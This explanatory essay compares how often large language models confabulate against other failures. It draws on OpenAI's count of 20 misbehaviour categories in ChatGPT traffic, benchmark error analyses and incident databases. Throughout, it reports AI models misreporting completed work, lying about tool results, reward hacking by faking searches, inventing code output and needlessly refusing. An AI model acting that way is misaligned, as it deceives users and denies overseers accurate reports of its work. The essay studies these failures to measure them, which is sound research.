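Even a fair ranking of models by how often they confabulate doesn't show whether confabulation is more common than sycophancy, refusals or any other failure. OpenAI has come closest to finding out, by counting several kinds of failure in the same conversations.

### Twenty misbehaviours in ChatGPT traffic

In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which develops the method piloted for the GPT-5.4 Thinking system card. They mainly wanted to predict how often a new model would misbehave after release. To check their predictions, they also measured misbehaviour in real ChatGPT conversations, and these measurements are more useful than the predictions for ranking failures.

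The researchers randomly sampled conversations from four periods between August 2025 and March 2026, when ChatGPT was running four successive GPT-5 reasoning models. They used about 700,000 conversations for GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 for each of the other three models. They used graders built on GPT-5 to check the model's last reply in each conversation against 20 categories of misbehaviour. For categories such as deception, they also gave the graders the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it replies. All 20 rates have the same denominator, so they can be compared directly.

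The table gives the six most common categories for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 assistant turns (single replies by the model).

| Category | What the grader looked for | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | Information presented as true although the chain of thought indicates that it isn't | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresented work completion | A claim to have finished a task or answered a question without doing so | 256.0 | 259.1 |
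| Concealed uncertainty | Uncertain or incomplete information presented as certain or complete | 244.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | Misstated or invented results from a tool, such as a web search | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | Abusive, hostile or threatening content | 56.0 | 63.4 |

Fabricated facts were the most common failure for both models, although only about one GPT-5.4 reply in 310 contained any. Each of the other 14 categories appeared in fewer than one reply in 2,000 for both models.

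For GPT-5.4, the lead of fabricated facts over misrepresented work is too large to be due to chance. If the sample contained 700,000 turns, the top two rates correspond to about 2,256 replies with fabricated facts and 1,814 that misrepresented completed work. The difference is 442 replies, and its standard error is at most √(2,256 + 1,814), or about 64.

The top category's lead for GPT-5.2 could easily be due to chance. In 200,000 turns, the top three categories contain about 535, 512 and 488 replies. The first leads the second by 23 and the third by 47, and each difference has a standard error of about 32. The researchers also corrected GPT-5.2's figure for fabricated facts, which a transcription error had first put at 74, and which would have ranked fourth without the correction.

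Grading errors are a bigger concern than sampling error. Each category has its own grading instructions, so each may have its own rate of false alarms. For GPT-5.4, fabricated facts lead work completion by only 0.06% of replies, so the true order could be reversed if the grader for fabricated facts wrongly flagged 0.07% more replies than the grader for work completion did. Because these failures are rare, ruling this out would take a very large validation sample.

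The order also changes from model to model, and a quirk of one model can be more common than fabrication for a few weeks and then almost disappear. OpenAI's research summary *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI considers this a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its training rewards it. The rate fell to 11 per 100,000 in GPT-5.2.

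The simulated conversations ranked GPT-5.4's misbehaviours differently from real traffic. With GPT-5.4 replying in old GPT-5.2 conversations, the method predicted 127 fabricated facts and 339 cases of concealed uncertainty per 100,000 turns, which would have put fabricated facts fourth. OpenAI says the predictions were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5. In real traffic, GPT-5.4's most common misbehaviour was also about 1.5 times as frequent as its fourth most common, so the simulation isn't yet precise enough to rank the top four.

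### What the OpenAI categories leave out

OpenAI's "fabricated facts" category is much narrower than confabulation. A reply counts only if the model's own chain of thought indicates that the information is untrue. A confidently stated wrong birthday doesn't count if nothing in the model's reasoning indicates that the date is wrong. The category is therefore closer to deliberate deception, which clinicians exclude from confabulation, than to confabulation itself.

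Sincere errors are probably much more common. In OpenAI's earlier chart of ChatGPT traffic with browsing on, 4.8% of GPT-5's replies contained a major factual error, or 4,800 per 100,000. That is about 15 times GPT-5.4's rate of fabricated facts, though the ratio is rough because the two figures come from different models and samples. But even if replies with browsing on made up only a tenth of all traffic, and no other replies contained major errors, the rate would be 480 per 100,000, higher than the rate for any of the 20 categories.

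This doesn't prove that confabulation is the most common failure, because the list also lacks general categories for other common failures, such as sycophancy, needless refusals, ignored instructions and faulty reasoning. Any of these might be more common than sincere factual error. To compare how common they all are, OpenAI would need to add them to the list and give the graders a way to look up facts.

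The order could also change if the rates were per opportunity instead of per turn, because only some turns involve tools. If fewer than 64% of turns involved a tool, GPT-5.4 lied about tools more often per opportunity than it fabricated facts. The true share may be well below 64%.

Finally, the sample covers only part of ChatGPT's traffic. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, programming agents and software that calls the models directly. They also left out conversations with file attachments, which excludes many of the cases in which a model might misreport a user's document. All the models come from OpenAI, and the relative frequency of failures could be different in other companies' models.

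### Other companies' models on public conversations

Researchers outside OpenAI can't use its private traffic, but they can apply the same method to WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to share their chats in return for free access to ChatGPT. In the companion study *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had 15 models from four laboratories write new replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. GPT-5.4 then checked each reply for behaviour it considered misaligned and described any it found.

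This is a broader range of models than in the main study, but the published results rank the models, not the types of failure. Sheahan and Carroll gave the judge no fixed list of categories because laboratories disagree about what a model should be allowed to say. The judge could therefore count a made-up fact and a rude remark equally, as one misaligned reply each. Sorting the judge's written descriptions into categories would be a fairly easy way to find out whether fabrication is also the most common failure in other companies' models.

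The ranking of models closely matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that uses artificial conversations to look for dangerous behaviour. Among the 11 models on both lists, the rank correlation was 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll suggest, though they say they are uncertain, that everyday failures such as hallucination and poor judgement about refusals may explain much of the agreement. If so, a general "misalignment" score could partly measure confabulation.

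WildChat is also a poor guide to the categories at the top of OpenAI's list. Sheahan and Carroll used it to predict the rates of 19 misbehaviours for five OpenAI models. They marked six categories as most relevant to agents, including fabricated facts, concealed uncertainty and lying about tools, and the prediction errors for these six were about 37 times larger than for the rest. WildChat's conversations are old and short. About two thirds contain at most two user messages, so they offer few chances to misreport a long task.

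### Which wrong answers are confabulations?

Another approach is to collect a model's failures on a test and sort them by type. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google did this in *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), using 544 questions that most people find easy. They gave each question to 18 recent models six times, for a total of 58,752 attempts. In one question, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count the ones at the front with no steam rising from them.

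The models failed 5,823 times, about 10% of attempts. Wrong answers made up 95% of the failures, refusals 3%, answers cut off by the length limit 2%, and technical errors 0.1%.

The 95% figure mostly reflects the format of the test. Every question has a reference answer, so a model can fail only by being wrong or by not answering. It can't flatter a user, leak private data or abandon a long job. The figure also varies between models, since only Anthropic's models refused any questions. Claude Opus 5.5 failed on 8.8% of questions, including 1.6% that it refused, so refusals were nearly a fifth of its failures.

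The share of wrong answers that are confabulations depends on the definition. A model judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers to misreading an image, mostly by miscounting objects or misjudging a position or direction. Under the broad definition, a model that miscounts four mugs as five and answers "five" without hedging has confabulated, because it presented a false statement as fact. The judge found hedging in 19% of the cases it examined, which would make confabulation roughly 77% of all failures.

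Researchers who reserve "confabulation" for invention without any basis would probably exclude misread images. The clearest remaining cases are those in which the model accepted a false premise or gave the standard answer to a familiar riddle whose details had changed. These make up about 8% of all failures, while misread images are the largest category at 69%. The shares are approximate because the judge read only one failed answer for each combination of model and question. A second judge assigned the same cause in 84% of cases.

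*LinAlg-Bench* (Agarwal, Rajbhar and Tariq J., 2026) separates inventing an answer from making a mistake in the working. It gave ten models 660 problems about square matrices, which are grids of numbers, with three, four or five rows. The models had no calculator or other tools. An automated system identified the first error in each of the 1,156 wrong responses.

| First error, as a share of failures | 3×3 (100 failures) | 4×4 (394 failures) | 5×5 (662 failures) |
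|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sign | 33.0% | 31.2% | 17.2% |
| Other arithmetic error | 29.0% | 19.3% | 17.8% |
| Hallucination | 17.0% | 27.2% | 47.1% |

Agarwal and colleagues counted more sign errors than hallucinations for 4×4 matrices, 123 to 107, although at one point they call hallucination the dominant failure at that size. Hallucination was the most common failure only for 5×5 matrices. Each size had 2,200 responses, and the share classed as hallucination rose from 0.8% for the smallest matrices to 4.9% for 4×4 and 14.2% for 5×5.

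"Hallucination" here means that the model abandoned the calculation or made it up. In about three quarters of these cases, the model explicitly abandoned the calculation and then supplied an answer anyway. On the hardest problems, models often claimed to have used software they couldn't run. GPT-5.2, for example, wrote plausible code and then invented its output, which is confabulation under almost any definition.

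The ranking also depends on the mix of problems. Of the 312 hallucinations on 5×5 matrices, 237 came from problems that asked for eigenvalues, which are numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. The models failed almost 99% of these problems at that size. Without the eigenvalue problems, about 75 hallucinations would remain, compared with roughly 100 sign errors, so hallucination would no longer be the most common error.

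A wrong sign can also lead to a confabulation in the broad sense, because the model presents a false result as fact. Under that definition, all but a few dozen of the 1,156 failures would count. Fan and colleagues avoid this by treating faulty reasoning as a separate problem, which seems sensible for ranking failures. Otherwise "confabulation" means almost the same as "wrong answer", and it will be the most common failure on almost any test that marks answers right or wrong.

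### Incidents that reached the public

Some researchers study reported incidents, because tests can't show which failures cause trouble outside the laboratory. For *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database and other sources. They kept 68 in which a text chatbot had misbehaved and enough of the conversation was public to examine. "Misinformation and fabrication" was the most common of ten hazards, accounting for more than a third of the incidents. The next two, replies that lost track of the conversation and users manipulating the chatbot, accounted for about 10% each.

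This is only weak evidence that confabulation causes more reported incidents than other dysfunctions. The category includes clear confabulations, such as Meta's BlenderBot wrongly calling a Dutch politician a terrorist. But it also includes Microsoft's Tay saying that the Holocaust "was made up", which is at least as much a case of hate speech. Le Jeune and colleagues labelled that incident as both misinformation and discrimination. They warn against using such a small collection as a quantitative benchmark.

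A larger study gives a different order. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, examined 499 incidents involving text, images, audio or video. They assigned each incident every cause that applied:

- malicious use, in 198 incidents;
- problematic collection or use of data, in 86;
- undisclosed or unwelcome use of AI, in 80;
- hallucination, in 56.

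Hallucination contributed to 11% of incidents, and malicious use to 40%. But malicious use isn't a model failure. When a criminal uses a voice generator to impersonate a company's boss, the generator may be working as designed. Li and colleagues group faults in the system's own behaviour separately. Hallucination was the most common of these faults, appearing in 47% of the group's 118 incidents. It was also the most frequent cause of harm to the system's users, whereas malicious use mostly harmed other people.

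The two studies' findings conflict less than they seem to. *RealHarm* looked at chatbots that misbehaved, while Li and colleagues looked at harm from any kind of generative AI, including deepfakes. If we count only faults in the system's own behaviour, hallucination is the most common in both.

### Why incident counts need a denominator

The number of incidents that reach a database depends on much more than how often a model fails:

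reported incidents = uses × failure rate × chance that someone notices and reports the failure.

Suppose people use a chatbot 10 million times. It confabulates in 1% of uses and harasses the user in 0.01%. People report one confabulation in 100,000, because most go unnoticed, but they report one case of harassment in 100. A database of these reports would contain one confabulation and ten cases of harassment, although confabulation was 100 times more common.

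The best-known count of confabulations has this problem. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods in legal filings. It contained about 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill.

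The count tripled in under ten months, but wider use of AI, more careful checking of citations and a more thorough search by Charlotin could all have contributed. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of law students working at firms over the summer had used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. That increase is too small to explain much of the growth, but the survey doesn't cover people representing themselves, who Hicks notes are involved in most of the cases in the database.

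Case counts also depend on what each tracker includes. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) generally requires a court to have found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, so it misses inventions that nobody caught. A British tracker, which reached 100 cases in October, includes both suspected and confirmed cases (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). Adding the two counts would mix different standards and probably count some cases twice.

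Even a complete list couldn't show that confabulation outnumbers other failures, because Charlotin's database doesn't include them. A chatbot might give accurate but useless legal advice, or miss the strongest argument in a case, more often than it confabulates, but these mistakes rarely lead a judge to write about AI. The database does distinguish between types of falsehood. The legal researcher Riana Pfefferkorn lists made-up cases, false quotations, misrepresentations of real cases, and reliance on cases that later rulings have superseded.

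UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which AI legal research tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers to test questions. Because these figures are shares of all the answers tested, they are a much better guide to how often the tools fail than the number of court decisions is. However, the test questions may have been harder than the ones lawyers usually ask.

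### Evidence that other failures are more common

In July 2026, the AI company ChatSee published a report on more than 10,000 failures of AI systems in businesses. Hallucination accounted for less than 10% of them (Tarre, 2026, *ChatSee warns of AI failures beyond hallucinations*). "Resolution and escalation breakdowns", in which a system didn't solve a problem or pass it to a person who could, accounted for 31.1%.

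ChatSee's chief executive gives the example of a bank customer who reports suspicious activity to a chatbot. The chatbot replies politely and breaks no rules, but never alerts a human. This isn't a confabulation if the chatbot said nothing false, but the customer may still lose money. Failures of this kind should become more common as companies use models to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. ChatSee reports that failures to carry out actions correctly rose by 62% from a baseline in 2024.

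The figures are hard to rely on. ChatSee combined news reports, complaints, public datasets, recordings of AI agents and its own observations from 2023 to 2026, so its collection isn't a random sample. A source with many agent recordings would contain many failures to finish a task. The report also supports the argument that companies need new kinds of monitoring, which may well suit ChatSee's business. Some failures could also fit more than one category. If the bank's chatbot had told the customer that a human was looking into the problem, it would have both failed to escalate it and stated a falsehood.

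Still, ChatSee's conclusion doesn't contradict OpenAI's data. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts and programming agents, where failures to complete a task are probably most common. Confabulation could be the most common failure in ordinary chats but a minor one in customer service. Applying OpenAI's method to business agents would be a much better test than either source alone.

Studies of ordinary questions also provide contrary evidence. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists assess about 3,000 answers to questions about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with serious ones in 31% of answers, while 20% had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information.

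Sourcing faults therefore outnumbered inaccuracies by about three to two, but they included incorrect and misleading attributions as well as missing ones. If a chatbot credits the BBC with a claim the BBC never made, it has made a false statement about the source, which HalluHard would count as a hallucination. A chatbot that makes a true statement without citing a source may not have invented anything. Confabulation could affect anywhere from somewhat under 20% of the answers to as many as 45%, depending on how many sourcing faults were false attributions and whether outdated information counts.

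### How the choice of categories changes the ranking

The ranking depends on how researchers group the 20 categories in OpenAI's data. The table regroups them using GPT-5.4's rates per 100,000 turns. All categories stay separate except those combined in the first column.

| Grouping | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 categories separate | Fabricated facts, 322 | Misrepresented work completion, 259 |
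| 11 kinds of disallowed content merged | Fabricated facts, 322 | Disallowed content, 312 |
| Four kinds of false report about the model's own actions merged | Misreported actions, 509 | Fabricated facts, 322 |
| Seven kinds of false or unsupported statement merged | False or unsupported statements, 1,113 | Sexual content, 110 |

The four kinds of false report are misrepresented work completion, lying about tools, calculator hacking and false claims to be working in the background. All four concern what the model did, so it's reasonable to group them as misreported actions. Fabricated facts then drops to second place. The order is the same for GPT-5.2, with 348 for misreported actions and 268 for fabricated facts.

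The last row adds fabricated facts, concealed uncertainty and claims to have had experiences in the physical world. Of the four groupings, this is the closest to the broad definition of confabulation, and it accounts for about 77% of the labels. It leaves out sincere errors, and including them would make its lead larger.

Splitting a category has the opposite effect. If half of the fabricated facts were about people and half about everything else, each new category would have a rate of 161. Both would rank below misrepresented work completion, concealed uncertainty and lying about tools, even though GPT-5.4 would fabricate facts just as often. ChatSee has more than 150 categories, so comparing its rates with those from a list of 10 or 20 would be misleading unless the categories were equally broad.

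The merged rates are upper limits because one reply can have several labels. A reply in which the model invents a search result and claims to have finished the task may count twice. Misreported actions would still rank first for GPT-5.4 unless double counting made up more than a third of the 509. Williams and colleagues could settle this by publishing how often each pair of labels occurs together.

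The best grouping depends on what the ranking is for. A developer may want to keep false reports about tools separate from invented facts, because the two may need different fixes. A user deciding whether to believe a chatbot has more reason to combine them. Researchers should choose the categories before they see the results, as Williams and colleagues did for GPT-5.4, so they can't pick the grouping that favours one conclusion. Publishing the labels for each reply, with private text removed, would let others check whether the same failure still comes first under a different grouping.
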